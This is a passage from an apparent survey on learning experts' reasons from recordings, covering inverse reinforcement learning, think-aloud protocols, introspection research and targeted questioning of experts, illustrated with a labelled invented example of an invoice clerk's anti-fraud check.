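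Scobee and Sastry's method requires that no demonstration violate the constraint. A single skipped check for a verified supplier would therefore rule out the simple ban on unchecked payments. If the observer's list of possible constraints includes "never pay an unverified supplier without checking", the algorithm can adopt that narrower rule, which is much closer to the clerk's reason. Otherwise, the algorithm may infer no rule about checking, even though the skipped check is the action that best reveals the clerk's reason.

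Later methods, beginning with *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), build on this formulation. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains why they generally still assume a known reward. Different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so researchers fix the reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits. They therefore assume, rather than infer, whether an expert's unexplained check reflects a rule or a preference.

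### When different situations are enough

Some ambiguity in reward functions is harmless. For example, adding 10 to every reward or doubling them all doesn't change the expert's preferences. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the harmful ambiguity that remains when an observer sees the expert in only one environment. They prove that an observer can recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible by changing how actions lead to outcomes and watching the expert in each version of the environment. The number of versions needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem.

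Later proofs require less control. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observing an expert in two environments typically determines the reward, except for an added constant, if the environments differ in the right way and the expert follows the exponential choice rule. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) obtains similar results from several experts who share a goal but work under different conditions. A single expert is also enough if the conditions change over time and the expert adapts to them.

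That last case is the closest to office work. When a company introduces a locked supplier record, the observer gets a second environment without having to create one, provided that someone records the clerk before and after the change. But these proofs assume that the observer knows the expert's behavior in every state, how each environment works, and how the expert chooses. A few hours of recordings don't fully supply any of these. The 2022 paper also proves that identification can fail when the environment contains exogenous variables, which the expert's actions don't affect, such as the arrival of a fraudulent invoice.

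### When the expert isn't rational

More environments can't help if the observer has no idea how the expert turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which stands for all their reasoning, habits and biases. Together these must produce the person's observed policy π:

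p(R) = π

For any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation. The clerk might want nothing and follow a fixed routine, value every step for its own sake, or hate every step and always do what they like least. A clerk who wants fraudsters to be paid would also compare account numbers if their planner reliably chose the worst way to get what they want.

An observer who prefers the simplest explanation still can't rule out these absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They prove that, in any reasonable programming language, the three odd clerks above are about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length, so the clerk who wants fraud is about as simple as the one who wants to prevent it. They also argue,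 without proof, that a realistic account of a person would be longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify that person's biases.

Despite this result, people constantly work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which they call "normative assumptions". Some of these are easy to state for an invoice clerk, who usually wants the right suppliers to get the money and usually takes the more efficient way to pay them. Setting β to 1 in the calculation that led to 41 to 1 was an assumption of this kind.

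That choice has a large effect. With β = 0.5, the same skipped check favors the fraud hypothesis by only about 5 to 1, and with β = 2, by about 2,600 to 1. The ordinary recordings do little to narrow down β. Sixty checks without an omission would have a chance of about 1 in 2,000 at β = 0.5, but they are compatible with a β of 1, 2 or 20. The skipped check favors the fraud hypothesis at each of these values, but an observer weighing it against other evidence would need to know how strongly.

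*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which the standard models of human choice lead to the right reward even when they are wrong. A follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), examines how much errors in the model, such as a wrong parameter value, can make the inferred reward differ from the true one. It argues that no realistic model of human behavior will be completely free of such errors.

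Mistaken beliefs are an especially likely source of error at work. Suppose the clerk dealt with a fraud last month and now believes that one invoice in 50 is fraudulent, when the true rate is still one in 200. The clerk would then spend up to 1/50 × 1,000 = 20 units on a check. An observer who assumes that the clerk knows the true rate will conclude that a wrong payment costs 20 × 200 = 4,000 units, four times the real loss. Both explanations predict the same behavior, so the observer mistakes a false belief for a stronger dislike of losing money.

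New staff present a different problem because they are still finding out what works. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study how to infer the goals of someone who starts out acting poorly and improves. They prove that some methods work if the person's mistakes shrink in certain ways, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible. This is a reason to record people who already know the job well.

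### Using a planner to compare explanations

The clerk example had two hypotheses, both written by hand. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) automates both the search for hypotheses and their comparison. A robot receives one to three demonstrations of a task, and a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, proposes possible intentions. The model writes each intention as a short program that can contain goals, an order of steps, and conditions such as keeping a mug upright.

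A planner scores each proposed intention by computing how a sensible person with that intention could have acted in the same scene. A detour counts as evidence of an extra goal only if a more direct route was available. The score also favors specific intentions. If someone keeps a mug upright all the way to a coaster, "put the mug on the coaster" fits the demonstration but doesn't explain why the mug stayed upright, so "put the mug on the coaster and keep it upright" scores higher. The vision-language model uses the scores to revise its proposals, and the process repeats.

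Zandonati and colleagues compared this approach with a version that didn't use the planner's scores. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the robot's plan for a new scene met the demonstrator's true intention.

| Test | Demonstrations | With planner scores | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects in a 2D simulation | 1 | 30.4 | 18.7 |
| Moving objects in a 2D simulation | 3 | 58.9 | 22.4 |
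| 2D tasks with conditions, counting or filtering | 3 | 24.0 | 14.5 |
| Sorting and tidying with a real robot arm | 3 | 57 | 10 |

On the robot arm, the method identified the correct intention for three of the four tasks, even from a single demonstration, while the version without planner scores identified none. Four tasks are too few for a reliable percentage, but planner scores also helped in the simulated tests. Most of the improvement seems to come from comparing what the person did with what they could have done.

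The results for tasks with conditions are the most relevant to protective checks. The method succeeded on only about a quarter of these tasks. One was to move the circles to the top right if there was a triangle, and otherwise to move the boxes there. "Pay if the numbers match, and otherwise ask the manager" has the same form. An agent can't learn what to do when there is no triangle from three demonstrations that all contain one.

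### Adding a few words from the expert

Language can rule out explanations that behavior leaves open. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines demonstrations with short instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". In the paper's example, a robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A single path around the laptop could mean that the user wants the robot to avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, or move in a curve.

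A language model reads the instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. During training, the method randomly alters the other numbers and penalizes the reward model if its score changes. This resembles the gaze penalty in GABRIL, but it uses language instead of eye tracking to identify what is relevant. This method makes causal confusion less likely by discouraging the reward model from relying on details irrelevant to the user's instruction.

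In simulation, a method that used the same instructions without masks needed, on average, 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well. Hwang and colleagues also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. When they used the learned rewards to choose the arm's paths, the shortfall from the best available path was 44.8% smaller than with the earlier method, and 59.4% smaller when the masks were perfectly correct.

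Some instructions were deliberately vague, like "Stay away" with no object. The language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path and used the difference to suggest what the user might have meant. Across six simple preferences, its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. The masks it produced from these clarified instructions contained fewer irrelevant details, but they still left out about 12% of the relevant ones.

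That kind of omission would matter for the invoices. If a clerk says "Watch for changed bank details," the model can reasonably infer that it should keep the account numbers and ignore the order of the supplier list. "Be careful with payments" is too vague to support that inference, and a mask that left out the account number would train the agent to disregard the one detail that reveals a fraud. Like gaze data, even a perfect mask shows only which details matter, so it can't teach the agent what to do when two numbers differ.

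### Why office screens are harder

Zandonati and colleagues tested their method only in the 2D simulation and on a robot arm, and Hwang and colleagues tested theirs only on a simulated and a real arm. Work on screen recordings has tended to recover actions instead of rewards. *The Invisible Mentor* (2025), for instance, infers users' actions from screen recordings to recommend better workflows. The GUIDE benchmark comes closer because it tests whether models can identify a user's intentions, but it doesn't infer a reward that an agent could use in new conditions.

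One obstacle is the number of states. The Pittsburgh road network had about 300,000. A form with 20 fields that can each hold ten different values has 10²⁰ possible states, and a desktop contains many such forms. Rawat and Rust point out that inference usually requires solving the forward problem once for each reward function under consideration. Neural networks can approximate the solutions, but Rawat and Rust note that finding a good approximation can be very hard.

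The clerk example avoided this by reducing the screen to a single fact, whether the account was already verified. Choosing that fact required most of the insight. An observer who tracked the invoice's date or amount could watch the clerk skip checks for verified suppliers and see no pattern. A language model could suggest which facts to track, as it suggests intentions in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, and common office tasks may be familiar enough for its suggestions to be good.

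Inference also requires a model of what each action leads to. Taxi drivers have a road map, and robot researchers have physics simulators. Developers can build a copy of a payment program, as MyPCBench did for other applications, but the copy won't include suppliers who change banks, managers who take leave, or fraudsters. If the observer's model leaves out fraud, the clerk's check appears to have no benefit, and the observer can only conclude, wrongly, that the clerk enjoys checking or is following a rule.

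The last difficulty is that a choice is evidence only in comparison with its alternatives, and a recording shows only the option the expert took. Skalse and Abate mention earlier research on observers who assume the wrong set of options, an error known as choice set misspecification. The planner for a robot arm has a short list of options: pick something up, move it, or put it down. The clerk could also have phoned the supplier, put the invoice on hold, or asked a colleague, and none of these options appears on the screen. If the payment program requires the clerk to open the old invoice before continuing, then opening it wasn't a choice and is no evidence of what the clerk wants.

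## Having the expert think aloud while recording

An expert who talks while working can mention things that never appear on the screen, such as a supplier they considered phoning and why they didn't. A think-aloud protocol is a record of what a person says about a task, either while doing it (concurrent) or while reviewing it afterwards (retrospective). Psychologists have used the method to study how people play chess and solve physics problems, but they have long disagreed about how much to trust what people say in these protocols.

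### What people can put into words

The standard theory comes from *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980). In their model, people can report a thought only if they are attending to it or can still remember doing so. Attention is narrow, and short-term memory holds perhaps four familiar items at once. For example, someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head will at some point have the intermediate result 315 in short-term memory and can say it aloud, but someone adding 3 and 4 just recalls the answer and has no intermediate step to report.

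Ericsson and Simon distinguish thinking aloud from explaining. People who think aloud voice thoughts they are having anyway. If a thought is a picture or a position on a board, putting it into words takes time but requires no new reasoning. Explaining requires further thoughts, such as a motive the person hadn't yet put into words. Selecting what to report also adds work. In Ericsson and Simon's example, a driver who has to name every traffic hazard must keep checking each thought against that instruction. By that standard, a clerk who mentions only the risks in each invoice is doing more than thinking aloud.

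Concurrent speech mostly fails by leaving things out. People tend to fall silent when a task becomes demanding, and some thoughts pass too quickly to voice. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who considered a protocol "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". Retrospective reports have gaps too, but they can also contain things that didn't happen. After 20 similar invoices, a clerk may recall the wrong one, or fill a gap with general knowledge of how people ought to pay invoices. Ericsson and Simon therefore recommend asking people immediately after the task what they remember thinking on that occasion, instead of how they usually do it.

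### Instructions and a sample transcript

The classical instruction is to concentrate on the task and say whatever comes to mind, without describing or explaining it to anyone. Many people find this unnatural, so *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) recommends practicing first on something simple, like multiplying 24 by 36. The person should speak in fragments such as "carry the 2" and "one forty four". Complete, well-ordered sentences suggest that the person has started talking to a listener.

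The observer might tell the invoice clerk, "Pay the invoices as you normally would, and say out loud whatever goes through your mind. You don't need to explain it to me." If the clerk went quiet, the observer would say only "Please keep talking", which doesn't suggest a topic.

Software can now remind people to keep talking. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked people to "say everything that is going through your mind" while they played unfamiliar video games, and a message appeared after about ten seconds of silence. The researchers also told players that a detailed "think-aloud explanation" mattered more than speed. That wording blurs the distinction between thinking aloud and explaining, and may have encouraged some players to explain.

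Here is an invented transcript of the clerk paying an invoice for 640. An analyst has coded each remark as a goal, a cue (something the clerk noticed that affects what to do), a decision, or a check.

| Time | On the screen | What the clerk says | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The new invoice opens. | "Harlow. Get this one paid." | Goal |
| 0:03 | No change | "Six forty, under ten." | Cue |
| 0:05 | No change | "So, now." | Decision |
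| 0:07 | The last paid invoice opens. | "Where's the last one… March." | Goal |
| 0:11 | No change | "Four four one seven… four four one seven. Same." | Check |
| 0:17 | The old invoice closes. | "Okay." | Decision |
| 0:19 | The clerk clicks "Approve payment". | Nothing | None |

Without sound, the recording would have a ten-second gap between opening the old invoice and closing it. The speech shows that the clerk spent most of that time comparing two numbers. "Under ten" presumably refers to a limit of ten thousand, which the clerk's actions alone could place only between 9,400 and 11,200.

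The transcript still contains no reasons. The clerk doesn't mention fraud, what they would do if the numbers differed, or why large invoices wait until the afternoon. Ericsson and Simon report that protocols generally lack motives and reasons unless participants are instructed to give them. An analyst who wrote "to prevent fraud" beside the check would be guessing, and a rationale that a model generates after the fact is also a guess. To limit such guesses, researchers work out in advance which methods a person could use for the task, and they test whether separate coders label the same transcript the same way.

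### Whether talking changes the work

A recording is less useful if talking changes how the expert works. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that thinking aloud may slow people down but won't change the steps they take, while explaining their thinking may change both their speed and their steps. In one early experiment they review, 40 people who thought aloud solved as many discrimination problems on average as 20 who worked silently, but took about 50% longer.

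The largest test of the prediction is *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011), a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The studies compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than those who worked silently. Both kinds of speech tended to slow people down. Ericsson co-wrote both the theory and the meta-analysis, so independent evidence would be especially useful.

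In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assigned 640 people to think aloud and 60 to work silently on the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. On the same problems, the think-aloud group succeeded 49% of the time and the silent group 53%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.067). The think-aloud group took 125.1 seconds on average, compared with 117.7 for the silent group. Problems that were hard for one group were also hard for the other, so talking doesn't seem to have changed how people reasoned. But with only 60 silent participants, the study can't rule out a small loss of accuracy.

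Asking people to explain their actions has clearer effects. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment by Gagné and Smith in which people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Those who had to give a reason for every move needed fewer moves and later did much better on a harder version. In another study, clinical psychologists who had to explain their judgments took two or three times as long and appear to have weighed the evidence differently than before. The psychologists are the closest of these groups to an expert at work, so their result suggests that a clerk who explains each payment may not be demonstrating their usual method.

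Nearly all of this evidence comes from people working on set tasks with no colleagues or customers around. Ericsson and Simon point out that patients would often be frightened or confused if doctors voiced every diagnosis they considered. A clerk in an open office may also keep quiet about a supplier they distrust, even though an agent would need that kind of thought.

### Causes people can't observe in themselves

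Even a fluent explanation can be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people explaining their behavior often name a plausible cause instead of remembering the actual one. In one of their experiments, 52 passersby in a store judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

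In another experiment, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorizing eight such pairs doubled the average frequency of the answers the pairs were meant to prompt, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said things like "Tide is the best-known detergent".

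If Nisbett and Wilson are right, the clerk's explanation may be no better than an outsider's guess. The clerk could say they sort the supplier list to make suppliers easier to find, when they actually do it only out of habit.

Ericsson and Simon reply that many of these experiments required information that people never had in memory. A shopper who sees the stockings in one order can't remember how they would have chosen in another. In other experiments, the questions came too late or invited people to theorize. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan and what intermediate results they reach, which is mostly what thinking aloud is supposed to capture. They also say that their experiments don't rule out accurate reports of mental processes, for example from people interrupted at the right moment. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a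 philosophy paper, argues that skeptics have confused the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest experimental reply. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or movies that differed on nine attributes, such as size or quality of plot, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The researchers also estimated these weights from the choices. For the average participant, the correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of movies. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for accuracy were worse at identifying the weights. Participants therefore seem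 to have known something about their choices that an observer couldn't infer. They were less accurate about the shortcuts they had used to combine the attributes.

But people can also defend choices they didn't make. *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* describes choice-blindness experiments in which participants pick the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes hands them the other one as if they had chosen it. Some then explain why the face they rejected is more attractive.

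These findings suggest that some of the clerk's statements are more reliable than others. "I'm comparing the account numbers" reports what the clerk is attending to and is very likely true. "The manager signs the large ones at noon" is something the clerk has learned about the office, and someone else can confirm it. An explanation for a habit the clerk never consciously chose would be the least reliable, though it might sound just as convincing as the other two.

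### The steps experts no longer notice

Practice makes the steps of a task harder to report. When people first learn a task, they attend to each step and can report it. Ericsson and Simon compare the effect of practice to compiling a computer program, which makes the program run much faster but hides its intermediate results. The expert sees the situation and acts, and the steps in between no longer pass through short-term memory. A novice can therefore sometimes report a step that an expert can't. Researchers have also noticed that chess grandmasters tend not to mention information that leads them directly to a move.

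After several thousand invoices, the clerk may no longer read "four four one seven" aloud. They may glance at both numbers, recognize the familiar one and say "fine", or say nothing. The comparison still protects the company, but the audio contains no more evidence of it than the video does. A new clerk who reads every digit aloud would make this step clearer, but might be a worse example of how to do the whole job.

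Reminding experts to keep talking won't recover thoughts they aren't having, and pressing them for an answer can produce a false one. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment in which a boy played a wheel of fortune where pictures signaled whether he would win. He learned to predict the outcome correctly but said he didn't know how the pictures differed. When the researchers pressed him, he gave a description that contradicted the signals.

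Experts aren't silent about everything, however. In their 1998 article, Ericsson and Simon say that top performers haven't automated their thinking, and that they voice the planning, evaluation and reasoning that make them better than others. Both claims can be true if some parts of a job become more automatic than others. A clerk might say a lot about a disputed bill and nothing about a routine comparison. Protective checks are often routine, because the expert repeats them many times without finding anything wrong, so an agent may not learn the reasons for them.

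An unusual case may make an expert aware of a step they have stopped noticing. In a study of anagrams, people who solved a long series with the same simple rearrangement of letters didn't report the pattern, but they noticed it when the rearrangement was more complex. If the researcher slipped in an invoice with an unfamiliar account number, the clerk would probably stop and comment on it.

### Asking for reasons anyway

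Commercial tools don't follow the classical instruction. Anthropic's "Record a skill" feature captures the user's voice along with the screen, clicks and typing, unless the user mutes the microphone, according to *How to create custom skills*. Anthropic advises users to talk through what they are doing, because narration supplies context that the screen can't, "like why you skip a step" or choose one option over another. Claude then drafts a skill file, which the user can read before saving.

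Ericsson and Simon would count this as a request to explain, but Anthropic's aim differs from a psychologist's. A psychologist wants to know how someone thinks when nobody is asking, so it is a problem if the questions improve that person's performance. A company that wants its invoices paid correctly may be glad if the questions make the clerk more careful than usual. The explanation can also reveal what the clerk would do if a check failed. If the clerk says, "If these didn't match, I'd ring the supplier", the agent learns of a response that a silent recording of ordinary invoices would not contain.

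That sentence is still a prediction about what the clerk would do, so it is weaker evidence than a memory of an actual mismatch. Ericsson and Simon warn that answers about hypothetical situations can't come from memory of what a person thought, because the situation never arose. The clerk may also invent a reason for sorting the supplier list, and an outdated habit would then become a rule in the skill file.

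Talking also uses up recording time, since Record a skill stops after about ten minutes. If the clerk takes 30 seconds per invoice, a silent recording covers 20 invoices. A 6% slowdown, as in the Game of 24, would reduce that to about 19, and a 50% slowdown, as in the early experiment on discrimination problems, would reduce it to 13. With the 50% slowdown, the chance of recording a fraudulent invoice would fall from about 10% to 6%. That reduction is worth accepting if the clerk explains even one important check.

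To get some of both benefits, the clerk could think aloud for most of the recording and explain their actions only on the last few invoices. The early part would show what they normally attend to, and the later part would add reasons. If the clerk explains a check they never mentioned earlier, either it has become automatic or they thought of it only when they had to explain, and someone should find out which.

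Anyone reviewing the skill file would also benefit from knowing which reasons the clerk stated and which the model inferred. This is hard to check later with Record a skill, because once Claude has reviewed the recording, Anthropic keeps a set of screenshots but not the audio or video. This limits how much sensitive material Anthropic stores, but a manager who questions a line in the file six months later can't replay what the clerk said.

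### Linking speech to the screen

Speech recorded at work is full of words like "this" and "same", which mean little without the screen. In 2021, Krosnick and colleagues proposed Think-Aloud Computing, in which software encourages people to speak as they work and stores their speech together with the state of the application. According to *PointAloud* (Gmeiner, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2026), the method captured subtle intentions and reasons that ordinary documentation often misses, for a similar amount of effort.

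Gmeiner and colleagues identify several practical problems with systems that record people thinking aloud. Users don't know what the software is capturing, forget to speak, and get feedback that is either distracting or too faint to notice. They also need something in return for the effort. PointAloud, a prototype for working on architectural floor plans, shows live feedback beside the mouse pointer, where users are probably already looking. A language model turns their remarks into short notes attached to the relevant part of the plan. When a user later selects a note, PointAloud highlights the path the pointer took while the person was speaking.

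Twelve professionals compared PointAloud with a version that only displayed a live transcript. They felt that the full system helped them more in using their spoken thoughts and keeping track of their design process. These impressions of a design tool don't establish that the notes contained the designers' real reasons. The stored pointer path could still help teach agents. If the clerk says "same" while moving the pointer from one account number to the other, the path identifies what they compared, but OpenCUA's pipeline would have discarded it.

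### Analyzing speech at scale

Coding transcripts by hand used to limit most think-aloud studies to a few people. Wurgaft and colleagues automated the work for the Game of 24. One model transcribed the recordings, and another converted each transcript into a graph of the calculations the person had considered. Human coders took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 transcripts, so all 4,947 would take about 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded the full set in under two hours for $74. It agreed with the human coders less than they agreed with each other, though its graphs were usually similar to theirs.

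The graphs include calculations that people tried and abandoned, which a record of their final answers would omit. They also suggest that 47% of those who failed a problem that required division never tried dividing. But getting people to talk was harder than processing what they said. Despite repeated reminders, 1,240 of the 6,400 attempts contained no relevant speech. The Game of 24 is also unusually easy to code because the researchers know every possible move in advance, and nobody has a similar list for accounts work.

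Liu and colleagues applied the method to a setting closer to computer use. Their dataset, from October 2026, covers 64 people playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal. It pairs speech with 136,876 actions from 144 completed games. The team recorded speech because actions alone are ambiguous. A player who keeps pushing an object may be experimenting, carrying out a plan, or acting on a mistaken belief.

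GPT-5.6 Sol used the speech and actions to judge when players had understood each rule of a game. The researchers checked 100 of these judgments and found 97 correct. The model found evidence of understanding for 78.1% of the main rules that players could have observed. However, only 228 of the 1,057 completed levels had evidence that the player had understood every main rule introduced by that point. In the rest, players had either succeeded without understanding a rule or never made it clear that they understood it.

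Players were often imprecise about the rules they did mention. In half of the completed games, they described at least one rule without all of its conditions, timing or amounts. One player said that an enemy followed their path but not how far behind, which was enough for the player to lead the enemy on a detour. An agent given the comment "I check the bank details on the odd ones" has a harder task, because it needs to know what makes an invoice odd.

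These players were learning something new, so much of their thinking was probably slow and deliberate. An expert doing familiar work may leave larger gaps. Liu and colleagues also kept only completed games and didn't compare their players with silent ones, so the dataset can't show how speaking affected play.

Neither they nor Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether agents learn better from narrated recordings than from silent ones, and Anthropic's guidance on Record a skill reports no such comparison. The GUIDE results offer indirect support for narration, since models chose better help when they received labels based partly on what people had said. A direct test would be to draft two skill files from the same recording, one with the sound and one without, and see whether an agent using each file refuses to pay an invoice with the wrong account number. Both files would have to come from the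 same recording because a clerk might work differently when not talking.

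## Asking the expert about particular steps

An expert can narrate a whole recording without mentioning a step whose purpose the agent can't infer. Rationale elicitation means asking an expert why they took a particular step and when they would skip it. It can run as a loop in which a model drafts a procedure from the recording and picks out the steps whose purpose is uncertain, the expert answers questions about them, and the model revises the draft. The expert spends time only on those steps and can look at the recorded screen while answering.

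### Drafting and revising

Existing tools cover parts of this loop, but they mostly leave the expert to notice what is missing. OpenAI's *Record & Replay* guide advises users to refine a recorded skill by adding "hidden preferences that matter", such as naming conventions, default values and decision points. In *AppAgent-Claw* (2026), a person or another agent reviews the drafted descriptions and screenshots before anyone reuses the skill. The recorded sequence of actions stays fixed during the review, so a reviewer could explain the invoice clerk's sorting but not remove it.

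A draft does give people something to react to. One participant in the ALLOY study by Li and colleagues wanted a rough workflow first that they could adjust afterwards. But a hidden preference is easy to overlook, and the clerk may not realize that an agent wouldn't know why they open old invoices.

Experts evidently have rules to add for validating results and recovering from errors. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) compared handwritten skill files with ones that software generated from trajectories, and the handwritten files contained more of these expert rules. One was to compare currency symbols, decimals, dates and units.

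*OmegaUse-SOP*, which Baidu researchers built with a power company, comes closest to the full loop. After a model describes each recorded step, the user adds rules that don't appear on the screens and marks the values that change from one task to the next. The researchers tested the resulting procedure on five tasks in PVsyst, a program for designing solar power systems. Without the procedure, Qwen3-VL completed one task, Claude Opus 4.7 completed two and GPT-5.5 completed three. With it, all three models completed all five.

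The test had only five tasks, and the researchers counted a task as complete if any of three attempts succeeded. An agent that succeeds on only half its attempts would complete a given task 87.5% of the time by that standard, and would score five out of five in about half of such tests. When the researchers removed the model's descriptions of the steps, Qwen3-VL fell from five completed tasks to two, but they ran no test without the users' rules, so how much those rules contributed is unknown.

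Both rules printed in the paper came from watching an agent fail. One specifies which arrow raises a number, and the other gives the values in the user's request priority over the recorded ones. Waiting for failures works for mistakes like these, which appear quickly and do little harm. A missing account check would usually take far longer to show up, and would do far more harm.

### What different questions reveal

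The wording of a question affects whether the answer contains a condition the agent can use. The table gives invented but plausible answers from the clerk.

| Question | About opening the old invoice | About sorting the supplier list |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you do this? | "To make sure everything's right." | "It keeps things organized." |
| When would you skip it? | "If the account came from the locked record." | "If I was in a hurry." |
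| What would go wrong without it? | "We could pay a fraudster." | "Nothing, really." |
| Would you pay in case A? In case B? | Numbers match: "Yes." Numbers differ: "No, I'd ring the supplier." | List sorted: "Yes." List unsorted: "Yes." |

Asking "Why did you do this?" encourages a tidy explanation, because the clerk can name almost any sensible purpose without remembering anything, as Nisbett and Wilson's participants did. The two answers in the first row are also interchangeable, so an agent couldn't use them to tell the protective check from the incidental habit.

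The question "When would you skip it?" targets the part of the rationale that recordings usually lack. The clerk has to name a situation, so it is harder to answer with a platitude. But someone who has never skipped the step may just say "never". Asking what would go wrong without the step can then help, because an agent that knows the harm can work out when it couldn't happen. People can imagine some harm from omitting almost any step, though, so "Has that ever happened here?" is a useful follow-up.

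Asking the clerk to choose between two concrete cases shows how they would respond to a failed check, which may not appear in any of the recorded invoices. The clerk can answer quickly, but the answer may carry little information. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) found this in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, where robots asked people to choose between two movements. When the robots also asked which features had mattered to the choice, they learned people's preferences faster. The equivalent question for the clerk is which difference between the two invoices decided the choice.

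The model can then revise the skill file. The new line might read, "If the account numbers differ, do not pay. Phone the supplier on the number in our records. Skip this check for suppliers in the locked record." The clerk would probably have to supply the detail about which phone number to use, which matters because a fraudster who changed the account number on an invoice may have changed the phone number too.

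### Choosing cases that separate the reasons

Questions about concrete cases are most useful when each possible reason predicts a different answer. The clerk leaves large invoices until the afternoon, and ordinary recordings can't show whether this is because of a manager's approval, that day's receipts, or simple preference. In under a minute, the clerk could answer three questions about a large invoice at nine in the morning.

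| Situation at nine | Manager must approve | Company needs the money | Clerk prefers the afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager in, money not yet in | Pay | Wait | Wait |
| Manager out, money in | Wait | Pay | Wait |
| Manager in, money in | Pay | Pay | Wait |

The first two cases are enough to tell these reasons apart, unless the company needs both the approval and the money. The clerk would then wait in both cases, as would a clerk who prefers afternoons, and the third case distinguishes between these two explanations.

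Whoever writes the cases has to think of the possible reasons first. If the real reason is that the bank charges less after noon, the clerk will answer "wait" all three times, and the agent will wrongly attribute the delay to preference. An open question should therefore come first, with the cases as a check on the answer. Even then, the clerk's predictions could be wrong.

Asking experts general questions about themselves is a poor substitute for asking about particular steps. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for an hour each about their lives and character. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas, such as how to divide money. GPT-5 predicted their answers correctly 40.0% of the time with the full interview and 39.2% of the time with no information about the person. Choosing the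 most common answer among the other participants did as well, at 40.7%. Follow-up questions tailored to each person were no better than fixed ones.

In 85% of the errors, a second model found nothing in the interview that pointed to the person's answer over the alternatives. Moral dilemmas differ from accounts work, where the clerk often has a rule to report. But the result suggests that an agent that needs to know what happens when two numbers differ should ask that specific question.

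### Yes-or-no questions and leading questions

People who learn from a demonstration ask mostly about its details, at least when they can't ask about its purpose. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) showed 12 people two videos of each of four simple tasks, such as stacking colored circles. They let participants ask questions, but not about the purpose of the tasks, on the grounds that nobody could explain it to a robot. Participants asked about 41 questions each. Of these, 82% concerned a feature of the task, such as whether color mattered, 14% asked the teacher to judge an action, and 4% asked for another demonstration. Because of the restriction, the 82% doesn't show that people prefer such questions to "why?". Language models have since weakened the reason for the restriction.

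About 81% of the questions called for a yes-or-no answer. In a second experiment, 18 people taught a robot, which asked them scripted questions, to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a drink. They took about 3 seconds to judge a movement, 7 to answer a question about a feature, and 24 to give another demonstration. Thirteen of the 18 thought the feature questions were the smartest, although more people found requests for a judgment easiest to answer.

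Short answers can leave out a condition. One person told the robot yes, then wrote on the questionnaire that it "would only work for a full box of cereal". The robot would have learned a rule that fails as the box empties. A clerk who answers yes to "Should I compare the account numbers?" could similarly be leaving out the suppliers in the locked record. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest building robots that can handle answers like "sometimes".

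They also noticed that people who ended a question with "right?" strongly expected a yes. If an agent asks, "You're checking for fraud, right?", a busy clerk may agree even if they opened the old invoice to see how the last payment was labeled. The agent could instead show an image of the old invoice and ask, "What were you looking at here?", which doesn't suggest an answer.

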